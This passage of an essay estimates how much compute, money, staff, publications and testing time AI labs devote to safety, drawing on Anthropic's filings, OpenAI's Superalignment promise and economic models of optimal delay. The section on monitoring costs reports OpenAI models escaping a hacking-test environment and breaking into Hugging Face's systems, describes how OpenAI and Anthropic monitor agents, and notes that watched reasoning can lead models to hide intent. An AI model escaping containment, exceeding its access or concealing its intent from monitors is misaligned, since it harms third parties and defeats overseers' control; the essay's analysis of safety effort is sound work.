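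His results allow a rough check on whether a planner would go further. Raising the customers' permitted loss from 34.5% to 69.1% takes away about six months' worth of services and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 9.7 percentage points, or about 1.6 points per month. At $10 million a life, 1.6 points are worth about $160,000 to each American. One laboratory's services are unlikely to be worth that much per person in a month. Even if the risk at full speed were only 5%, giving up a month of services would reduce the risk by an amount worth about $9,000 per person, which is more than a month of American GDP, about $7,000 per person. On these assumptions, the planner would accept losses much larger than 11.5% and a safety share well above 15%.

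But this assumes that safety research is extremely effective. Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory spends $100 billion on compute over the 18 months. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% then shifts about $10 billion to safety and removes 38% of the total hazard. On the risk curve Jones uses for society as a whole, $10 billion removes about 0.01% of the risk. The first assumption makes safety spending more than 3,000 times as effective as the second does, and neither is based on a measurement of what safety research has achieved.

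## Money and computing power actually spent on safety

Gan sets his reference laboratory's safety share at 5% of all compute. The closest measurement from a real laboratory comes from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work. Combined with the company's accounts, this figure suggests that safety received about 4% of all its compute, at a cost of roughly $360 million over six months.

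The figures for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are harder to interpret. In 2023 it promised 20% of a specific portion of its compute to research on controlling superhuman AI, but people familiar with that research say OpenAI never delivered the compute. In 2026 it announced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it monitors, a figure unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023.

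The figures for two companies don't give society's total spending on safety work, because charities, governments and other AI companies pay for it too. The figures also mostly leave out salaries.

### Anthropic's accounts

Companies must publish their accounts before selling shares to the American public, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows in unusual detail how a leading AI laboratory spends its money. Tom's Hardware used the accounts to work out where the compute goes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

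| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The first two rows come from the accounts, and the last two are Tom's Hardware's estimates. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers, or at most 34% including free users. The remaining 66% or more went to training new models, research, and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

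Safety research falls within that last category, but the accounts as Tom's Hardware describes them don't list it separately. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how much goes to training, research and customers. Reuters saw an earlier draft of the prospectus in September. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose in that draft how much it had spent on safety research. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

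A prospectus may be a poor guide to how much a company cares about safety. After reading Anthropic's published filing closely, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. Some of those costs wouldn't appear as safety spending anyway. For example, The Indian Express reports in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay may have cost it a good deal in later sales.

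Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This legal form allows its directors to spend more on safety than would maximise profit, but doesn't set an amount.

### One week in July

A month before filing the prospectus, Anthropic published direct measurements of its own compute use. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and starts with Anthropic's figures for the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. In research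 that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%.

The 12% doesn't come on top of the 6%, and the two aren't the ends of a range. If agent-run research is part of all research, and a is its share of research compute, then

0.12 × a + y × (1 − a) = 0.06

where y is the safety share of everything else. Since y can't be negative, agents accounted for at most half of research compute that week. If they accounted for a fifth, safety received 4.5% of the rest.

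One likely reason for the difference is that training a large model takes an enormous amount of compute, all of which counts as capability work. Infobae notes that safety research usually needs less compute than such training. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's similar caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

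The safety share also depends on which week was measured. A big training run in mid-July would have lowered it, and a round of tests before a release would have raised it. One week of data can't show which of these happened, or whether the share is rising. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate a slowdown, and it plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor them.

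When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls its figures conservative for that reason. How much higher they would be under a more generous rule depends on the amount of mixed work. If it took up another 4% of research compute, a number invented here for illustration, counting half of it as safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 8%.

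The press sometimes conflated the categories. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. A reader who applied the 12% to all $8.95 billion would get almost $1.1 billion for six months.

### From a percentage to dollars

A better estimate applies the 6% only to research compute:

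6% × $5.93 billion = $356 million

This is 4% of the $8.95 billion, and a little over $700 million a year at the same rate.

The estimate assumes that the July week was typical of the six months before it. It also treats all of the $5.93 billion as AI research, although some of it paid for staff to use Claude for other things, which makes the estimate too high. But free access may have cost less than the maximum of $640 million. If it had cost nothing, the estimate would be $394 million, or 4.4% of all compute. Anthropic uses several kinds of chips, and a dollar may not buy the same amount of computing on each, so a share of chip time isn't exactly the same as a share of cost.

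Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year. If safety's share was already 6% in the first half of 2025, spending on safety compute grew from about $72 million to $356 million. Jones's and Gan's models differ on the effect of that growth. On Jones's curve, risk falls as society spends more on safety, so the extra money helps. In Gan's equations, safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute, so a fivefold increase at a constant share does not speed up learning. Whether safety effort is growing therefore depends on whether dollars or shares matter, and neither model includes an empirical test of this.

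The accounts also differ from the split that Gan assumes:

| | Gan's reference laboratory | Anthropic, first half of 2026 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 62% |
| Safety research | 5% | 4% |
| Customers, including free users | 45% | 34% |

The 62% figure would be 69% if free access had cost nothing. Gan's 64% threshold for taking extra safety compute from capability research falls between the two, so these figures neither confirm nor rule out his view that Anthropic is above it.

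With fewer chips serving customers, Gan's 11.5% limit on customer losses allows less compute to be moved to safety. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, his formula gives a constant safety share of only about 11% for Anthropic's estimated split, instead of 14.8%.

None of this includes salaries. In 2025, compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The other $5.3 billion included staff costs. Safety's share of that remainder could be well above 6% if safety research needs more people and fewer chips than capability research.

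### What the compute could have earned

The $356 million is what the chips cost, not what Anthropic could have earned by using them to serve customers. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion from paying customers and spent $2.38 billion serving them, so each dollar of serving costs brought in about $6.80. At that rate, the compute used for safety could have brought in $2.4 billion.

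That figure overstates what safety really cost the company. The $6.80 is an average, and the next customer would probably pay less. Anthropic also pays fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. A laboratory that cut its safety research might well use the chips to train its next model instead of serving customers.

Still, the cost of safety compute is probably higher than its price, for both the company and the planner. In the planner's rule, C′(x) is everything society gives up for another unit of safety, including services that customers would have paid for. An estimate of the optimum that uses only the price of chips will understate the cost of safety and so overstate the shortfall.

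Anthropic's safety effort seems to be limited by how long compute takes to arrive rather than by cash. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Compute is nearly fixed in any given month, so more for safety means less for something else, but over two years the company can buy more for every use.

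### Shares set aside for public benefit

Anthropic's share sale may also create a large new source of charitable money. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company has issued about 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary, worth about $63 billion at the assumed listing price of $74. The company's seven founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares.

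Nobody has spent this money yet, and it would count as safety effort only if it paid for safety work. But spending even 1% of the subsidiary's shares on safety each year would add $630 million, nearly as much as the estimated yearly cost of Anthropic's safety compute. The shares could lose much of their value before anyone sells them, and the founders could change their minds.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

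In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI that is smarter than all people combined. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team less than a year later, when about 25 people still worked on it.

In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. He spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's were far below 20%. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. One of the six people said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious projects.

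All six sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their shares in the company. Five said that access to compute got worse after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while the sixth said the problems had existed from the start. All six agreed that the team got far less than 20%, and Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had struggled for compute. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. There is therefore good evidence that the team received much less than people expected, though Kahn gives no figure for what it did receive.

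OpenAI's promise is less clear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for a total of 20%, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

Suppose the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 could do one unit of work a year. Giving the team 20% of it every year for four years would provide 0.8 units, while giving 5% a year would provide 0.2. OpenAI's total compute was growing, and if it doubled every year (an invented rate), the company would have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units over the four years. The team would then get about 5% of the total on the generous reading of the promise, and 1.3% on the other. In the fourth year alone, it would get at most 2.5%.

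So OpenAI could have kept what sounded like a promise of a fifth of its computing power by providing about the share that Gan assumes for an ordinary laboratory, or much less. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, a low share in the first wouldn't have broken the promise. That defence became harder to make once OpenAI disbanded the team, unless it planned to give the compute to other people doing the same work.

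The word "secured" is ambiguous too. Kahn takes it to mean the computing resources available at the time, but it could also include chips that a company has ordered but not yet received. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's compute contracts at roughly $800 billion in total over about ten years, and a fifth of that is $160 billion. A fifth of the compute Anthropic was using in early 2026 would cost about $14 billion over four years.

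The promise also covered only research on controlling superhuman AI. Other teams at OpenAI worked on safety too, and after the Superalignment team ended, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would put more emphasis on testing models under development. The compute that Superalignment failed to get was a loss to its own research, but it doesn't measure OpenAI's whole safety effort.

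### The cost of watching models

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. A month later, OpenAI announced that it had greatly expanded its monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes how the monitoring works. Software reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, while other programs examine the model's internal state. They send anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes and stops the run if staff can't clear it in that time.

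OpenAI put the cost at roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors. (Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to the calculations that change it during training.) The company said it would not pass this cost on to customers, and didn't say how much of its total compute it was monitoring. If monitored inference makes up a share f of all compute before monitoring, then monitoring's share of the new total is

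0.2 × f ÷ (1 + 0.2 × f)

| Share of compute that OpenAI monitors, f | Monitoring as a share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 17% |

Monitoring therefore can't reach 20% of OpenAI's compute at this rate, even if the company monitors everything. At first the system covered training and tests in which the most capable models used tools, and all inference by Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. By November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). So f has probably risen since August, though the cost per unit may have changed too.

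Monitoring counts as safety effort because it guards against harms that people worry about, such as a model breaking into other companies' computers. But it differs from research, which produces knowledge that can make later models safer, including those of other laboratories. Monitoring mostly protects against the model a laboratory is currently running, and its cost rises and falls with the amount of risky work. A laboratory that halved its training of dangerous models would also halve its monitoring bill, and would appear to have cut its safety effort.

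High spending on monitoring doesn't guarantee that it works. OpenAI's earlier research found that reading a model's reasoning doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent.

Anthropic also screens what its AI agents do. Soni reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and that the screening system blocked about one in 47,000 of their more than a billion decisions. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. Business Today reports that a second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Infobae describes this oversight separately from the 6%, and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as uses of the 6%. If the 6% leaves out the compute for screening, the $356 million understates Anthropic's total safety effort.

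### How one laboratory can have four safety shares

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard way for companies to report their compute. Their aim is to let outsiders check whether a company has really slowed down its capability research. They illustrate it with an invented laboratory:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
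| Serving customers | 21% |
| Programs that check for misuse by customers | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

If all the research in the fourth row is safety research, it accounts for 4% of all compute, or 5.9% of research compute. If the checks for misuse also count as safety, the share of all compute doubles to 8%. Those checks add 19% to the compute that goes to customers. A company could truthfully report any of these four percentages, and a careless reader might not realize that they all describe the same laboratory.

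The invented laboratory's 4% and 5.9% happen to be close to the estimates for Anthropic, and its 19% is close to OpenAI's overhead for monitoring. The example shows how a company could report a monitoring overhead of 20% and still devote less than a tenth of its compute to all safety work combined.

| Published or estimated figure | What it pays for | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, OpenAI, 2023 | Research on controlling superhuman AI | Compute secured by July 2023 | Public promise, which Kahn's sources say OpenAI never met |
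| 6%, Anthropic, July 2026 | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations and similar work | Compute for AI research, in one week | Disclosed by the company |
| 12%, Anthropic, July 2026 | Safety projects | Compute for research carried out by AI, in the same week | Disclosed by the company |
| About 4%, Anthropic, first half of 2026 | The same work as the 6% | All compute | Inferred from the 6% and the accounts |
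| About 20%, OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring | The inference compute that it monitors | Disclosed by the company |

### Drawing the line and checking the numbers

Companies that use the same denominator could still draw the line between safety and capability research in different places. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which counts work as capability research when it serves both aims equally, so applying it could lower Anthropic's 6% but not raise it.

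Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain why someone might want a strict rule. They want to limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities, and a company under such a limit has an incentive to relabel its work. They consider missing capability research much worse than including something harmless by mistake. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense if the aim is to slow AI progress.

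Reports designed to limit capability research would tend to understate safety effort, perhaps by a wide margin. A strict rule for what counts as safety research leaves out work that also makes a model more useful. Leaving out small projects lowers the estimate too, because five people with hardly any chips may contribute a lot to safety even if they add little to capabilities.

Companies may also misreport their figures, by mistake or on purpose. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks, describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that they counted as having no effect on capabilities, and let an outside auditor check everything. They would eventually like the figures included in financial disclosures, where false statements can lead to legal liability. Even with extra safeguards, they expect an error of about 6% when a company tries hard to distort its figures.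 If that means 6% of the company's compute, the error is small compared with capability research, which takes up most of the total, but larger than the entire share that Anthropic seems to give to safety.

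## Staff and published research devoted to safety

Researchers also measure safety effort by counting staff and papers. In March 2026, a count from public sources found 373 safety staff at four leading AI companies, or about 3.4% of their employees. The true share could be several times higher, because the companies don't publish these numbers and the count leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. Safety's share of published research ranges from about 2% to 18%, depending on whose papers one counts and how broadly one defines safety.

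### 373 people at four companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) together have 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a column reprinted in Mint. The companies declined to give the columnist, Parmy Olson, figures on their staff, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to investigate. The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, 119, which leaves 254 for the other three together.

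Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It defined safety work broadly, to include aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and making sure that chatbots don't drive users into psychosis. A count of only the people working to prevent catastrophe would be smaller.

To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, the firm also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. Many bug bounty participants don't work for the company, so the 373 may include some people who aren't among the 11,000.

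A search of public profiles misses employees who have no profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety. Job titles are also becoming less helpful, because companies now advertise much of this work under names such as evaluation infrastructure, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or compliance. Olson accepts that the count probably misses some relevant staff.

### What the companies' objection would imply

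OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none gave her a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply.

The table shows what the share would be if the true number were two or five times higher. The third column is based on the assumptions that only half of the employees do technical work, which is an invented figure, and that all safety staff are in that half. The last column shows how much of their working time the other employees would have to spend on safety to make up the difference.

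| Full-time safety staff, or the equivalent | Share of all employees | Share of technical staff | Time needed from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373, as counted | 3.4% | 6.8% | None |
| 746, twice as many | 6.8% | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| 1,865, five times as many | 17% | 34% | 14% |

It is easy to believe that actual safety effort is twice what Glass.ai counted. That would take less than an hour and a half a week from each of the other employees, or a few hundred more full-time safety staff whom Glass.ai missed. Five times the count would require more than five hours a week from everyone, including lawyers and salespeople. If only technical staff contributed, they would need to spend 29% of their time on safety. That seems a lot for companies racing to release better models, but the public evidence can't rule it out.

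When Anthropic counts compute, it classifies work that serves safety and capability equally as capability work. If it counted safety staff the same way, it would leave out some of the people it says Glass.ai missed.

### A moving total

The share of employees working on safety depends on the date of the count, because the total changes quickly. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The 119 safety staff would have been 13% of the 2024 total and are 2.2% of the 2026 total. If the company grew at a steady rate, it had about 3,100 employees when Olson's column appeared, and the safety share was 3.8%.

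Many of the new employees probably don't do research. The research organisation Epoch AI found that, in a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Hiring salespeople lowers the safety share of a laboratory's workforce even if the number of safety staff stays the same.

Safety's share of research staff would be more informative, but nobody has published it. If half of Anthropic's estimated 3,100 employees did research (another guess), the 119 would be just under 8% of its research staff. That is not far from safety's 6% share of research compute in July, so both measurements could be roughly right, but this check is too crude to confirm either.

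### The workforce outside the largest companies

Many other people work on AI safety at charities, universities and research institutes. In 2025 the whole field had roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents, counting two people who each spend half their time on safety as one. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

These numbers come from a list of 67 active technical organisations and 49 others. The person who compiled it made an informed guess at how many staff each organisation had, based on its team page, LinkedIn and recent research. The same person's estimate for 2022 was 400, but part of the increase comes from adding organisations the earlier list had missed.

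The guesses can be too high or too low. One organisation appeared twice on the technical list, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The policy list counted 25 people at a research centre, though someone who works there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very powerful AI. But the list leaves out researchers who divide their time between safety and other subjects. Past revisions also repeatedly added people who had been in the field for years but had been missed. If the current count has a similar gap, there are 900 to 1,200 technical researchers instead of 600.

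Adding Glass.ai's 373 to the 1,100 would count some people twice, because the list behind the 1,100 includes a few company teams. For example, it gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety researchers, though one reader put the team at more than 40. The list also defines safety more narrowly than Glass.ai does. If both definitions are accepted as they are, the total is less than the sum of about 1,470 because the counts overlap.

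Training programmes may enlarge this workforce quickly. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Assuming fellowships last three months on average, that adds at most about 600 years of full-time work, and some fellows will leave the field afterwards. Many programmes reject more than 97% of applicants yet still don't fill all their places, so funding more places at those programmes might not produce more researchers.

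### Safety's share of AI papers

Published papers are easier to count than people, and researchers have counted them on a much larger scale. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the number per year more than quadrupled over that period, but that safety made up only about 2% of all AI research, which was also growing. That share implies more than two million AI articles in total.

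ETO's earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, also found that safety was a tiny part of the field. Semafor reported at the time that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 papers American authors published from 2017 to 2021, and 1% of papers from China. ETO considers only articles with English titles and abstracts, so the Chinese figure leaves out work published only in Chinese.

AI safety research had no standard definition, so ETO wrote a very broad one that includes security and related concerns, and trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit it. ETO warns that the model produces some false positives, and even a low error rate matters when safety articles are rare. For example, imagine that 1% of articles are about safety, and that the model finds all of them but also wrongly accepts a hypothetical 1% of the others. The measured share would then be about 2%,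 and about half of the articles labeled as safety would be about something else.

Semafor also notes that ETO's parent organisation received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that might like to see the subject described as neglected. ETO's choice of a broad definition is some evidence against bias, because a narrow one would have made the share look even smaller.

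The 2% figure is now out of date, at least for the most prestigious research. A language model classified the 55,794 papers accepted at the leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) by title and abstract. Safety's share rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, not yet including that year's NeurIPS. This count uses a narrower definition of safety than ETO's, with separate categories for fairness and for the truthfulness of models.

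It is harder to tell how much of the rise is new effort. In 2026 only 16% of the safety papers had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth came from other researchers. Some of them may have started working on new problems, while others may have started calling their usual work safety. Over the whole period, 28% of the safety papers were about interpretability and 20% about alignment training. Only nine papers were about AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it tries to.

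### Papers from companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images) from five large AI companies and six leading American universities. The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's model o3-mini to help identify those about safety or reliability, and found 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

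Safety's share of papers depends on whether the totals Strauss and colleagues give for all generative AI include the safety papers. They list 2,157 papers for the companies and 6,104 for the universities, but say they examined 9,439, which is the sum of the two totals plus the 1,178 safety papers. Safety's share is 18% at the companies and 13% at the universities if the totals include the safety papers, and 15% and 12% if they don't.

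| Papers counted | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI research with English titles and abstracts (ETO) | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Three leading conferences | 2026 so far | 8.3% |
| Generative AI, six universities (Strauss and colleagues) | 2020 to March 2025 | 12–13% |
| Generative AI, five companies (Strauss and colleagues) | 2020 to March 2025 | 15–18% |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. ETO's total includes a huge number of papers that apply AI to other subjects and rarely have anything to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues look only at the kind of AI that now worries people most, and they count reliability as part of safety. People can therefore cite the first row to argue that safety is neglected, or the last row to argue that it isn't.

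Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or the use of AI in medicine and finance. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. That may be the right choice for someone who cares mainly about loss of control, but under the broad definition, the overall share hides a shortage of research on what happens after release.

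### Classifying publications by title

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) compared individual companies using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while the DeepMind index starts in 2023. He gave the titles to a Google model, Gemini-Flash-3, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

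Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who considered it robust. But the samples are small, the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and titles often give little information about a paper. Rounding also means that a paper with a 51% chance of being about safety counts as a full safety publication, while one with a 49% chance doesn't count at all.

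The Anthropic result also leaves out many of the company's safety posts. A reader who replied to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic puts these on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. If more safety posts moved there over the years, the safety share on the main site would fall even if the company published just as much about safety. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog's posts.

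### What companies choose to publish

Another reader's objection applies to every count of company papers. AI laboratories rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors could copy it, but many still share safety work. DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science research, which lowers the share of its papers devoted to safety but doesn't show how it divides the work on its main models.

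This bias is easy to calculate if one knows how selective the companies are. Let P be safety's share of a company's published projects, and suppose that it is k times as likely to publish a safety project as any other. Safety's share of all its projects is then

P ÷ (P + k × (1 − P))

If safety makes up 18% of companies' published research, the upper figure from Strauss and colleagues, its true share of their research depends on how selectively they publish. The true share is 10% if companies are twice as likely to publish safety projects as other projects, and 4% if they are five times as likely. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual ratio. It may be below 1 for some subjects, since a company has good reason to hold back findings that could hurt its sales or attract regulators. If companies were only half as likely to publish safety projects as other projects, the true share would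 be 31%.

A change in k can be mistaken for a change in effort. Finke suggests that Anthropic's capability teams may simply have become more vocal, for example about its programming tool Claude Code. If a laboratory publishes eight safety papers and eight others in one year, then eight safety papers and sixteen others in the next, safety's share of its publications falls from a half to a third, though its researchers may have divided their time the same way in both years.

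### Why more staff or papers need not mean less risk

Applying the planner's rule requires knowing how far another unit of effort lowers the probability of catastrophe. Counts of people and papers can show that a field is growing, or that hardly anyone is working on a certain problem, but they don't measure that effect.

A few people can achieve a great deal. Olson mentions that a core team of about a dozen at DeepMind, a company of roughly 4,000, did most of its Nobel Prize-winning work on protein structure. A dozen safety researchers could be just as productive, or could spend years on a method that fails on more powerful models. Their impact also depends on whether the company listens to them, so a hundred people who can delay a dangerous release may reduce risk more than three hundred who can only write reports about it.

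Paper counts measure risk reduction even less directly. Publishing a new safety method doesn't reduce risk if no developer applies it. A company can also reduce risk by fixing a dangerous fault without publishing anything. Citations help a little, because they show which work other researchers noticed. In the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, company papers had about 78 citations each and university papers about 22, with credit divided among the authors' institutions. But a widely cited paper may be one that helps other researchers make models more capable.

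People disagree about whether more safety staff would help. One reply to Finke claimed that nothing the companies' safety teams do could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without them because governments would be easier to persuade to shut the companies down. This view is extreme, and the reply offers no evidence for it. But a headcount can't refute it, whether the true number is 373 or 1,865. Refuting it would take evidence of what the teams have changed, such as how often the same model does something dangerous with and without the safeguards they built.

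## Time spent testing before training, use and release

A developer can also make AI safer by testing a model for longer or holding it back until better safeguards are ready. These delays take few extra staff or chips, so counts of money, people and papers mostly leave them out.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their most advanced work for safety reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days for now.

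### One more week of testing

The planner's rule applies to weeks of testing as well as to dollars. The main cost of another week is that it postpones the model's benefits. It may also add some danger, for example if the model would have helped to stop hackers or pandemics. The planner stops when the expected harm avoided equals these two costs:

−p′(t) × L = B + h × L

Here t is the number of weeks of testing, and p(t) is the probability that the model causes a catastrophe once it is in use. L is the total loss, B is what a week with the new model is worth compared with a week with the old one, and h is the extra probability of catastrophe from waiting another week.

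The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose testing can remove a 1% risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, and every four weeks of testing halves the remaining risk. A week with the new model is worth $5 billion to society, and each week of waiting raises the risk from other dangers by 0.01 percentage points, an expected loss of $10 billion. Testing at first avoids expected losses of $173 billion a week. After 14 weeks that falls to $15 billion, which is the weekly cost of delay, so the planner stops.

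A firm that bears 1% of the loss and gives up $0.5 billion of profit for each week of testing stops testing after six weeks. That is eight weeks short of the social optimum, even though the firm has no rival to beat.

The planner's testing time is much more sensitive to h than to B. Doubling the weekly benefits to $10 billion shortens the test by less than two weeks. If waiting added 0.1% to the risk each week, perhaps because a careless developer was catching up, the planner would stop after three weeks. Above about 0.17% a week, the planner wouldn't test at all.

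A real planner would also adjust the length of testing to the results. Two weeks without bad results are a reason to stop, while signs that the model deceives its users are a reason to continue. According to The Next Web, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner similarly argued that a laboratory should get enough time to meet a safety standard rather than a fixed delay. Testing lowers the risk only if a bad result can change what the developer does.

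### Why models of delay disagree

Economists have studied the broader question of how fast society should adopt a powerful new technology whose dangers it doesn't yet understand. The answer depends mostly on how people learn about those dangers.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the technology has a disastrous flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, comes to light at a rate of 50% a year regardless of how many people use the technology. If no flaw has come to light after two years, the chance that one exists has fallen to 8%, and after four years to 3%. It is therefore better to start slowly and speed up later, as Acemoglu and Lensman find.

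Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technological growth can be a reason for slower adoption. In their model, a more productive technology does more damage when something goes wrong, and this damage can outweigh the extra output. Firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt the technology at the wrong pace. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively propose both taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular industries.

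Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead considers learning through use. If a flaw comes to light only when people use the technology, waiting two years leaves the 20% chance unchanged, and society loses two years of benefits. Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, because harms then show up sooner and regulators can react to them. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

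This argument works best for harms that society can survive and reverse, because nobody would learn anything useful from an extinction. Gans himself recommends small experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage. Whether that works depends on how much a small trial reveals. If using the technology at a tenth of full scale uncovers a flaw just as quickly, two years of trials without trouble lower the probability of a flaw from 20% to 8%. If uncovering it takes ten times as long, the same trials lower the probability only to 18%.

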